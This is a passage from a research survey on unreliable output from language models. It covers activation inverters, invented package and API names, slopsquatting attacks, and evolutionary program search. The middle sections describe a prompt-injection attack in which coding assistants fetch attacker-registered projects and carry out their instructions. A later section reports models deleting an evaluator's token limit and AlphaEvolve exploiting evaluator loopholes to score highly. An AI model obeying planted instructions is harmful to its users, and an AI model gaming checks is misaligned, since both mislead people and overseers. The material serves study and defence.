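Each text has one question about its gist and one about a detail. For a text about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, the gist question asks what the text says overall, and the detail question asks for the event's number in its series. A judge compares each answer with the original text and scores it from 0 to 4, and the researchers divide the score by 4. A wrong date and a refusal to answer both score 0, so the scores measure how much information the method recovers but not how often it invents something.

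The remedy in this case is preference training. The inverter writes eight versions of each text, and training makes the best version more likely relative to the worst. The ranking gives 35 per cent weight each to gist and detail, and 30 per cent to the overlap in names and numbers,

2 × shared items / (items in the original + items in the reproduction).

If the original contains Alice, Paris and 2024, and the reproduction contains Alice and London, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4.

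Zhao and colleagues used activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. The familiar test consisted of 1,560 new texts of the six kinds used in training, including news, encyclopedia entries and chatbot requests. The table gives results for inverters built from the same model that produced the activations.

| | Llama gist | Llama detail | Mistral gist | Mistral detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
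| Best earlier method | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Inverter before preference training | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Inverter after preference training | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Training only on the best versions hardly helped, so the contrast with the worst ones mattered. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B, one round of preference training barely changed the overlap in names and numbers (0.232 before, 0.228 after), so these gains are not evidence that the inverter invents less. The share of highly repetitive outputs from the Llama inverter rose from 0.6 to 28.4 per cent. The model that judged the results had also supplied the training rewards, so the inverter may partly have learned to produce whatever that model scores highly.

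The test on unfamiliar text used 250 harmful requests and 250 one-sentence patient summaries, with activations from Llama. The last column gives the score for answering without any information about the text.

| | Earlier trained methods | Inverter before | Inverter after | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of harmful request | 0.54–0.66 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Patient's main complaint | 0.46–0.52 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
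| Another clinical finding | 0.01–0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Age within two years | 0.32–0.39 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Sex | 0.99–1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Correct name | 0.01–0.09 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Invented name | 0.87–0.99 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The inverter rarely invented names before preference training, and the training slightly raised the rate, so the improvement over earlier methods comes from the two-step design. The earlier methods are asked "What is the patient's name?" and almost always answer, whereas the inverter can leave the name out. The count of invented names also includes placeholders such as "NAME_1", which would not all mislead a reader. Preference training improved the recovery of intent and complaints, but it reduced accuracy on the patient's sex to the level of answering with no information.

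A low rate of invented names doesn't make the rest of the text reliable. One summary described a 17-year-old with chest pain. Before preference training, the inverter wrote about a sore throat, fever and a swollen lymph node. All three earlier methods mentioned warfarin, a blood thinner that the summary didn't mention. Warfarin may be a default answer for medical texts.

### Distance from the training data

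These two papers report unsupported detail, often at a high rate, but they do not show that error grows with distance from the training data. Lek and colleagues trained on web text and tested on 12 datasets without sorting them by familiarity. Zhao and colleagues counted invented names only in the clinical summaries, so they have no rate on familiar texts for comparison. Their other tests on unfamiliar inputs used different questions and scoring. A direct test would count unsupported claims about comparable texts at increasing distances from the training data.

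Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They applied Anthropic's released autoencoders, unchanged, to fine-tuned versions of the original models. For each of four models, they used 20 versions trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. They measured how far fine-tuning moved each activation, on a scale where 1 is the typical spread between ordinary prompts.

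On prompts about the secret word, the median shift for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.72, and the fraction of variance explained fell by 0.31. For Gemma-3-27B, the shift was 0.52 and the fraction fell by 0.045. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shift was 0.30 and the fraction rose by 0.10. The Qwen autoencoder became unusable on a version of the model with extensive further training on code. Large changes can therefore break an autoencoder, but the decline in reconstruction does not depend on the size of the shift alone. The fraction of variance explained measures reconstruction, which can remain good even when nearly every statement is implausible.

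Verbalisers can still be useful on altered models. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which tested 12 models with secret words, the secret word appeared in explanations at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. But a verbaliser may produce the correct word without reading it from the activation. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues had verbalisers describe the difference between the original and fine-tuned activations, a kind of input absent from their training, "book" came up frequently whatever the secret word was. The high success rate for the model whose secret word was "book" may therefore reflect a default answer, like those from a fallback distribution.

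## Invented package and function names, and how attackers use them

Anyone can look up whether a software package exists, which is not possible for the truth of a description of an activation. Researchers have checked millions of names written by code-generating models against public lists, so there are good estimates of how often the models invent them. Invented names also raise a new problem, because an outsider can change what the checker accepts.

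### How a model writes a name that does not exist

A package is a bundle of code that developers download and install. Most Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from one called npm. A program uses a package by calling its functions by name. The functions a package offers to other programs are its application programming interface, or API.

Suppose a user asks for a program that reads a rare file format. If a suitable package appeared often enough in the model's training data, the model is likely to give its name. Otherwise, the model can make up a plausible name, because package names mostly combine ordinary words in a few familiar patterns. It makes up a birthplace for an obscure person in the same way.

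A name produced this way passes almost every check. The program around it is grammatical, and the name follows the registry's rules and describes what such a package would do. Only looking up the name or trying to install the package reveals that it doesn't exist. Invented functions are similarly hard to catch, because Python normally raises an error for a missing function only when it reaches the line that calls it.

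Most invented names are not misspellings of real ones. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) counted the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. Only 13.4 per cent were one or two changes away, and 48.6 per cent needed at least six. About 9 per cent were real JavaScript packages that the model had offered for Python. Almost none were packages that PyPI had since removed.

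An invented name is often the model's most probable answer, in which case drawing more samples mostly repeats it. Invented names do not come mainly from unlucky draws of improbable tokens. Discarding such tokens, as top-k and top-p sampling do, slightly raised the rate of invention. Spracklen and colleagues also reran 500 prompts that had led to an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back every time in 43 per cent of cases and never came back in 39 per cent.

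Sometimes the user supplies the false name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls this induced hallucination, and uses natural hallucination for cases where the model invents the name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models complied with a request to use a JavaScript package that did not exist. One answer included an install command, a list of options and a security tip. Another model, asked about a different nonexistent package, attributed it to Microsoft, which gives the reader less reason to check that it exists.

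### Rare and changing functions

The most direct evidence that rarity matters comes from *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024). It introduces CloudAPIBench, a benchmark of 622 short programming tasks that each require one particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. Jain and colleagues counted how often each function's name occurs in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code used to train models, and sorted the functions into three bands by frequency. A call was valid if it matched the required function and supplied the arguments it needs. The table gives the percentage of valid calls for four of the twelve models.

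| Model | Over 100 occurrences | 11 to 100 | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2 | 70.0 | 34.8 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8 | 57.3 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.0 | 22.7 | 5.2 |

Even the smallest of these models handled common functions fairly well, but the gap between it and GPT-4o more than doubled on rare ones. The counts describe StarCoder2's training data and are only a proxy for GPT-4o's, which are secret. The failures also include wrong arguments and calls to real but unsuitable functions, so the table overstates how often the models invented something.

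Functions in private code are an extreme case, because a model trained on public code has presumably never seen them. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested four small models on 200 calls from an internal Huawei project. On average, the models invented 12.75 per cent of the calls to public libraries and 85.25 per cent of those to the project's own functions.

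Newer benchmarks group functions by how recently they appeared or changed, instead of by frequency. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) compared functions that stayed the same across many versions of three Python libraries with functions that developers had added, removed or altered. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on the changing functions, and the gap was widest in the latest versions. A version's closeness to the model's training cutoff did not explain the decline. Stating the version in the prompt made no measurable difference, but supplying the documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

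Most of the errors in LibEvoBench were calls to real functions from the right library that did the wrong job. Checking that each function exists would catch none of these errors. An assistant with access to documentation may also miss them, because nothing indicates that it should look.

Weaker models can make cruder errors. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on tasks that required functions introduced or changed after December 2023. The model chose a wrong function, invented one or worked around the right one in 83.1 per cent of tasks, and in 41.9 per cent when the prompt included the function's name. The benchmark kept only tasks that the model had already failed three times, so these figures describe the kinds of error it makes rather than its overall failure rate. Examples of the function in use helped most, and with them the model completed 67.2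 per cent of the tasks.

### Invented packages in 2024 and 2026

Spracklen and colleagues' study, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, is still the largest count of invented packages. They collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. To get package names, they searched the responses for install commands, then asked each model which packages its code needed and which would suit the original task. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7 per cent were not in the package registries. The rate averaged 5.2 per cent for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7 per cent for the open ones.

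Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The table gives the results, in per cent, from the paper's fourth version (November 2026), which replaces all earlier figures.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Responses with an invented package | Responses without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
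| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0 | 2.2 | 31.5 |

By this count, the newer models are about level with the best model in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, which invented 3.6 per cent of the Python packages it named. DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model but does not stand out from the closed ones, as open models did in 2024. The open models in that study were far smaller, so size may explain the old gap better than openness does. The comparison is rough, because Churilov extracted names from install commands and code rather than asking the models to list packages. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so some of the newer models may have trained on them.

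Each of the five models invented the same 104 names, out of 2,282 distinct invented names in total. These 104 are under 5 per cent of the distinct names but account for about 42 per cent of all mentions of invented names. Churilov suggests that models from different companies may invent the same name because public tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, or because the models apply a common naming pattern where it doesn't hold.

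Churilov's earlier versions put the rates about a quarter higher and the number of shared names at 127. Their main mistake was treating the name in an import statement as the package name. A developer installs the web-page parser Beautiful Soup as beautifulsoup4, but the program imports it as bs4. A model that writes this import has made no error, even if no package called bs4 exists. The earlier versions also relied on package lists from 2025, which lacked packages registered since, and counted some strings that no registry would accept as a name. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections removed 296 of the 1,394 names counted as invented. Of these, 189 were correct imports, 51 were packages that already existed and 44 were invalid names.

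The new version checks each name against the live registries using two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It still counts a package as invented if someone registered it only after the model had named it. Some errors probably remain, because the list used to match imports to packages covers only about 1,157 common names.

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found that modern code models invented packages at a rate near zero on realistic programming tasks, after matching imports to packages. The other two studies used prompts on a much wider range of topics, including thousands that a model wrote from package descriptions. All five models Churilov tested invented more packages in response to these model-written prompts than to real programmers' questions. An ordinary developer may therefore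 see invented packages less often than the headline rates suggest.

### Recent topics

Spracklen and colleagues found that all 16 models invented more Python packages when prompts concerned recent topics. They compared prompts based on questions and packages popular in 2023 with prompts based on those popular earlier. They report an average increase of 10 per cent but do not specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. A relative increase is more plausible, since the three GPT models' overall rates were all below 6 per cent. One sentence in the paper reports the opposite trend, but this appears to be a mistake because it contradicts the results for individual models.

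Churilov's results on the same prompts are clearer. Every model did worse on recent prompts than on older ones, both for programmers' questions and for prompts based on package descriptions. Across the five models, the share of invented packages rose from 2.3 per cent for older questions to 3.1 per cent for recent ones, and from 4.8 to 5.4 per cent for the description-based prompts.

These topics were recent in 2023, and models released in late 2025 and 2026 had almost certainly trained on text about them. So the remaining gap may come from rarity, as in CloudAPIBench, because people have written less about newer packages. The questions about recent topics could also be harder for other reasons.

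### Small local models

Many developers run small open models on their own computers, and Churilov's results don't apply to these. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight of them in four programming languages. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39.2 per cent of the packages it named. Larger models of the same family had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower, but the improvement varied by language. The 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model invented 12.6 per cent of its Python packages and 44.8 per cent of its Rust packages. Rust is less widely used than Python.

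These figures depend heavily on the choice of prompts and method. Spracklen and colleagues measured Python rates of 13.6 and 16.6 per cent for what appear to be the same two models. The smaller model did much better in their test than in the newer test, and the larger model did somewhat worse.

Models have more trouble with web addresses than with simple package names. Packages for the programming language Go are identified by web addresses, and *Secure or Suspect* (2025) found that small models invented more than half of the addresses they gave for packages on GitHub, a site where developers publish code.

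Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 300 prompts, 105 of which they had written to provoke it into inventing packages. On the first attempt, 62 per cent of the responses contained code with no suspicious package. After a retry, the model still failed in at most 10 per cent of cases on several kinds of routine task, but in 73 per cent on the most provocative prompts. When it kept failing, the system passed the prompt to a larger Llama model, which also failed about 84 per cent of the time, so a second model from the same family is a poor safeguard.

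### From a wrong name to an attack

An invented package name normally does little damage, because the installation fails and the user notices. But anyone can upload a package to PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. If an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent, the next user who follows a model's suggestion to use that package installs the attacker's code.

In the search calculations, an invented name is an invalid candidate. A registry lookup rejects it, so it adds nothing to f, the probability that a sample is wrong and passes. If an attacker registers the name, the same candidate passes and f rises, although neither the model nor the checker has changed. The attacker can pick the names that raise f most, so the repetition that Spracklen and colleagues measured is useful to them, as are names shared by several models.

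The security researcher Bar Lanyado described the problem in 2023. It was named slopsquatting in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output, and squatting means registering a name that others will look for. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models often invented. The package had 30,000 downloads in three months. That count includes downloads by automated systems, so the number of people who followed a model's suggestion was probably much smaller.

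Churilov's study gives some idea of how often outsiders register invented names. A list of the names that all five models invented became public by accident on 30 April 2026 and stayed public until November. In that time, outsiders registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, or about 1 per cent of each group. Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest one. At least one of the 25 packages carried malware. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the files of the other 22, some of which may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

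### Squatting against AI assistants

The risk is greater when an AI assistant fetches and runs code itself, possibly without anyone checking the name first. Spira, Cohen and colleagues studied this in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026) and called the attack adversarial HalluSquatting. Their main case is GitHub, where a project's address includes the name of its owner's account. Users often give only the project's name, so the assistant has to supply the owner's name, which is usually an arbitrary fact, like a birthday.

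Spira and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for the addresses of 15 projects, 100 times each. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4 per cent of queries about the ten projects created in 2025, and in 0.9 per cent of queries about the five created between 2013 and 2018. The older projects were also far more popular, but the models identified the right owner only for projects that existed before their training data ended, which suggests that most of the failures come from a support shift. In 27 per cent of the queries about recent projects, the model named a nonexistent account that anyone could have registered.

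Searching the web first removed most of the errors. One coding assistant had the right address for a project in 93.4 per cent of cases when it searched before fetching, and in 0.9 per cent when it did not. It skipped the search about a third of the time, depending on the model it used and how the user phrased the request.

Fetching the wrong project is dangerous even before anyone runs its code, because assistants read the project's text, which can contain an attacker's instructions. Spira and colleagues tested this with a simulated attack, using an account they had registered. Six coding assistants fetched the planted project and carried out its instructions in 20 to 65 per cent of trials. In a similar test with general-purpose assistants that install add-ons called skills, the figure was 40 to 100 per cent. These tests used selected targets and only 10 or 20 trials each, so they show that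 the attack works but not how often it would succeed against ordinary users. The researchers informed the affected companies before publication and withheld details that others could copy.

The names of invented skills are also predictable. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that different model families produced some of the same names, and that the 500 most frequent names accounted for 57 per cent of all recommendations of nonexistent skills.

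### Why a lookup is not enough

Looking up a package name in the registry is easy and catches every invented name that nobody has registered. It fails once an attacker has registered the name, which is when the user needs protection. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) add in *Package Hallucinations* that an attacker can also write convincing documentation and set up a matching GitHub project, which may mislead even a careful developer. Allowing only packages from an approved list of well-known ones is safer, but it blocks legitimate new packages, and someone has to keep the list up to date.

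Lookups are more trustworthy for functions than for packages, because an outsider cannot normally add a function to an established library. Jain and colleagues built a system that retrieved documentation only when a lookup showed that the function the model had named did not exist. This worked better than always retrieving documentation, because irrelevant pages did harm. When the retrieved page was the right one only half the time, the share of a small model's calls to common functions that were valid fell from 84.4 to 67.3 per cent.

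For packages that do exist, a second check can examine the registry's records. Hillah and colleagues' detector uses a package's age, number of releases, author and description. In a test with obscure and made-up libraries, it raised ten flags that a simple lookup did not, all for the same two packages. Neither package was on a public list of known malware, though such lists help only after someone has reported a package. Hillah and colleagues did not establish that either package was malicious, and both may just be new.

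Raj and Sahu's detector works similarly and relies mostly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to GitHub. Half of the names it flagged already existed on PyPI, but the flagged names include ordinary import names of well-known packages, so the existing ones were not necessarily traps.

Another approach is to make the model invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues tested three methods for this on two open models. The table shows the percentage of packages that were invented.

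| Method | DeepSeek 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| Add relevant real packages to the prompt | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| Have the model check its own names and try again | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tune on answers with valid names | 2.7 | 10.3 |
| All three | 2.4 | 9.3 |

Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama because the model classified most names as valid. Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's pass@1 on a standard test fell from 51.4 to 25.3 per cent, and CodeLlama's from 19.6 to 16.4. If training also uses a registry to decide which names are valid, an attacker who has already registered an invented name can get the model to learn it as a correct answer.

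Registries can block some names. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm replaces malware it removes with placeholders. Companies can restrict developers to an internal registry of reviewed packages, scan new code automatically, and require a person to approve each new package. They can also record a cryptographic fingerprint of every approved file, so that the installer rejects any file that has changed since, but this doesn't help if the package was already malicious when the company approved it.

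## Repeated program edits in evolutionary search

In an evolutionary search such as AlphaEvolve's, a language model's input consists largely of its own earlier output, because later prompts include the programs that score well. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve work the same way. At step t, the model draws candidate y_t from q(y | x_t), and the system builds the next input, x_{t+1}, from the best candidates so far. The input therefore keeps changing even though the model stays the same.

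Selection favours high scores, so after many rounds the prompt may contain a long program full of odd constants, unlike most code that people write. But the model wrote nearly every program in the prompt, which may also keep the prompt close to what the model tends to produce. We cannot separate these effects using the best score in a run, because that score depends on both the evaluator and the model.

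### Edits without selection

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, isolated a language model's own tendencies by removing selection. They asked the model to change a program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 edits. The programs steer a simulated agent around a grid and are written in a small language made for that purpose. They counted how many different programs each chain of edits visited, and how many different structures those programs had when the details were blanked out. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard on the right, do nothing, otherwise turn right" are different programs with the same structure.

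The experiment ran 150 chains on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures, so over 93 per cent of its edits returned to a structure that the chain had already visited. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, visited about 143 different structures per chain, so the language the programs were written in allowed much more variety than the model produced.

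The wording of the instruction had a large effect on the number of different programs and structures produced. Gurkan and colleagues repeated four of the instructions 30 times each from the same starting program. The table gives the average counts in 300 edits.

| Instruction | Programs | Structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
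| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

Three of these instructions ask for a small change, so a model that keeps the structure is arguably following them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the neutral instruction "Generate a modified version of the program" led to only 9 to 17 structures, depending on the starting program. The effect of the wording was also hard to predict. Asking for "structural changes" led to 47 to 55 structures, but asking for "a change to the existing structure" led to only 4 to 7.

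The variety of programs also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with one structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 structures. Two models ran both with and without reasoning, and both produced more varied programs with it. These comparisons rest on only one chain for each model and instruction.

The experiment is good evidence of a pull towards forms that the chain has already visited, but weaker evidence that these forms are the most common ones in the training data. A model that never leaves its starting structure may only be making small edits. There would be better evidence of a learned preference if chains from very different starting programs all ended at the same few structures, but Gurkan and colleagues do not report such a comparison. The prompt also contained only the current program, so the model had no record of what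 it had already tried. The classical operator has no such record either, but its variety comes from random code, which may be useless. Nobody scored the programs, so the experiment measured how much they varied but not whether they improved.

The study did not measure invalid output either. When an edit broke the language's rules, the system returned it to the model with an explanation, up to five times, and then tried a second model. Only valid programs entered the chain. GPT-5 Mini without reasoning must have failed often, because it needed a limit of 15 retries to complete its chains.

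### Repetition and tuning in real searches

Real searches also repeat themselves, even though selection might be expected to break such loops. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The runs used four frameworks, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and five language models. The tasks were six mathematical constructions and ten programming-contest problems.

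In the median run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five rounds before. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some of the repetition is probably harmless, because a model may delete a common line and later need it again, and matches become more likely as deleted lines accumulate during a run. But the pattern held for every framework and model, so part of the search budget is probably used on ideas the search has already dropped.

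Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model label each edit by type. The most common type adjusted numerical constants. Edits that changed the design of the algorithm were less common, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.55 times those of other edits. The odds ratio was 3.58 for edits that brought in an outside code library, but that estimate is based on 104 edits, and the label for these edits was the only one on which the model did not agree well with a human checker.

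Much of the late progress on the mathematical tasks came from tuning constants. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only their constants, using a standard optimiser limited to 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the result matched or beat the best score of the whole run. In one case, the search had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that a search has found a new algorithm.

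### Where candidates fail

Programs that fail to run seem to be a minor problem in these systems. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program and sent each one to a model ten more times. For the median prompt, every new program ran and the evaluator accepted it. The new programs were almost never identical to the earlier best program, but their median score was 76 per cent of its score. These prompts had already produced a success, so typical prompts may do worse.

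Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, give counts for each stage of testing. A language model stores data about every token in its prompt, and a cache policy decides which of these data to discard when memory is short. Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve to search for a better policy. Nearly all valid edits parsed and loaded, but only 30 to 40 per cent then reached the minimum score on a small quality test. In the longest run, of 1,500 rounds, about 12 per cent of the edits passed every stage. (Elsewhere the paper gives 12 per cent as the share that passed the small test.)

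The parsing figure excludes edits that the system could not apply. Poudel and colleagues had to abandon one model, Gemma 4, because it wrote its edits in a form that OpenEvolve could not read. For the model they kept, however, most failures were programs that ran but did the job badly. These take longer to reject than broken programs, because a syntax check takes almost no time, whereas the small test took 60 to 90 seconds and the full one up to seven and a half minutes.

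The worst failures were programs that passed when they should not have. In two runs, the model deleted a short piece of code that limited how many tokens the policy could keep. The resulting policies discarded nothing and scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model with no compression. With the code restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in its evaluators. Such errors matter more in evolutionary search than in independent sampling, because a program with a falsely high score becomes the parent of later candidates.

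Over-specific programs can also pass the tests that guide the search. Contest problems have public tests for this purpose and private tests that decide the final result. In Pelleriti and colleagues' data, two of the four frameworks overfitted the public tests on at least 30 per cent of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

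### Dependence on the starting program

Poudel and colleagues' best policy ranks tokens by a weighted sum of three signals. The researchers had put all three into the starting program after reviewing earlier work. That program already scored about 91.2, and evolution added about 0.2 by adjusting the weights.

To test whether the search could find the three signals on its own, they restarted it from an older program that used five other signals. In five runs of 500 rounds each, no evolved program used any of the three, although all three were available. The original run, one of the five, reached 73.4. Another search started from a program based on a single, very different signal, and its best result was 6.2, below the 45 required by the first quality test.

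The model did better when Poudel and colleagues rewrote the older program to name the signals explicitly and limit edits to the scoring formula. A 500-round run from this version used one of the three signals and reached 90.1. A 1,500-round run found all three by round 1,073, but a cheating program later displaced that result. The model's input was therefore at least partly responsible for the earlier failure, since the same model could use the signals once the code drew attention to them. Each of these successes comes from a single run. Poudel and colleagues also used a fairly small model, and they expect that a stronger one might find such signals unaided.

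Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report a similar result in *ShinkaEvolve*. They started from another system's solutions to ten contest problems and improved them by about 2.3 per cent on average, but the new programs mostly stayed close to the original algorithms.

### Keeping the search varied

Most evolutionary systems include some protection against this loss of variety. OpenEvolve can sort programs into a grid by length and by how unusual their code is, keeping the best program in each cell. A short, unusual program can then survive even when a long, ordinary one scores higher. Many systems also divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs.

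ShinkaEvolve adds a novelty filter. Before it evaluates a new program, it converts the code into a list of numbers and compares this with the lists for other programs on the same island. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different, and the system discards it if it isn't. Lange and colleagues measured the filter's contribution only on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. The filter improved results substantially, though the judge added little to the similarity test. ShinkaEvolve needed about 150 evaluations to beat AlphaEvolve's solution to this problem. The filter saves evaluations, but it cannot supply a structure that the model never proposes, and if nearly all proposals are repeats, the system has to draw many samples to get each new program.

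Another remedy is to use several models. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did worse with only expensive models than with a mixture that included cheaper ones. They suggest that the cheaper models' ideas, though usually worse, added variety.

*Breaking Validity-Induced Boundaries to Expand Algorithm Search Space* (Sun and Shi, 2026) describes a method that gets variety by deliberately breaking programs. The method represents each program as a tree of its parts, then deletes a random part or swaps random branches between two programs. The resulting code often does not run, and a language model then repairs it or uses it as the basis for something new. In the number-pair problem, deleting the last part of t × t leaves "t ×", which a model might complete as t × (t + 1). Sun and Shi argue that a search restricted to valid code may never get from one working program to a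 very different one, because most of the programs in between are invalid.

They added this step to three existing systems and tested them on two standard problems: bin packing, which means fitting items into as few bins as possible, and finding a short route through a set of cities. Most results improved. In one system, the excess over the theoretical minimum number of bins fell from 4.4 to 3.5 per cent on the training problems, but in another it rose from 1.8 to 3.4 per cent on one test set. Routes became at most 4 per cent shorter, and the systems used 18 to 45 per cent fewer tokens on the route problem.

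Sun and Shi acknowledge that the results vary between runs. They also did not test random changes that keep the code valid, so the benefit may come from the randomness rather than from passing through invalid code. Either way, an invalid candidate can still be useful if the system can learn from it or repair it.

### New mathematics from evolved programs

Despite these weaknesses, evolutionary searches have produced new mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several.

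Part of the explanation is that the model usually did not have to propose the mathematical object itself. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each candidate is a program that searches for a good object within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials by ordinary code, each taking little compute. The relevant proposal mass is then the probability of writing a useful search method, which may be much higher than the probability of writing down the right object.

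They also used AlphaEvolve to look for general rules. One problem concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a space whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. The goal is to use as few points as possible. For three dimensions and primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the space. The first two terms match the best earlier bound, so the improvement is in the smaller terms. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer could check.

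In a related problem on Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The researchers simplified it by hand and found a better one, which the mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author, is describing in a separate paper. In a different Nikodym experiment, the results depended heavily on the prompt. Without hints, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the best known construction in two dimensions. When the prompt included the achievable size, but not how to achieve it, AlphaEvolve found constructions that matched the leading terms of the known size.

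Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding results "already within reach of current mathematics" and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya construction matched a published one except in a three-dimensional part of the space. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that publication, but its language model may have been trained on it.

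*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenEvolve to fill a grid of a given size with as many ones as possible, such that no three rows and three columns meet only in ones. OpenEvolve settled the exact maximum for three grid sizes and gave lower bounds for 41 more, for $15 to $30 per size. As a control, it also attempted seven sizes whose maximum was already known, and reached it in four. Many of the 41 new bounds may therefore fall short of the true maximum, though seven cases are too few to estimate well how many.

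Two of the seven programs behind the exact results and the matched values did little more than print a finished grid. As general rules, they would be as over-specific as a lookup table, but they are acceptable here because the grid is the answer and a computer can check it completely.

### What yields on unsolved problems reveal

A list of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls this number the missing "denominator" and offers a fixed set of open problems to supply it. In August 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's solutions to ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried. The cost is also unclear, because Willison gives it as under $2,000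 per problem, while OpenAI's statement, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026), seems to give about $2,000 as the total for all ten.

In a small trial reported in *ai examples*, Rozhon (2025) gave GPT-5 about 50 open problems, with little more than the problem statements, and judged a few of the results nontrivial.

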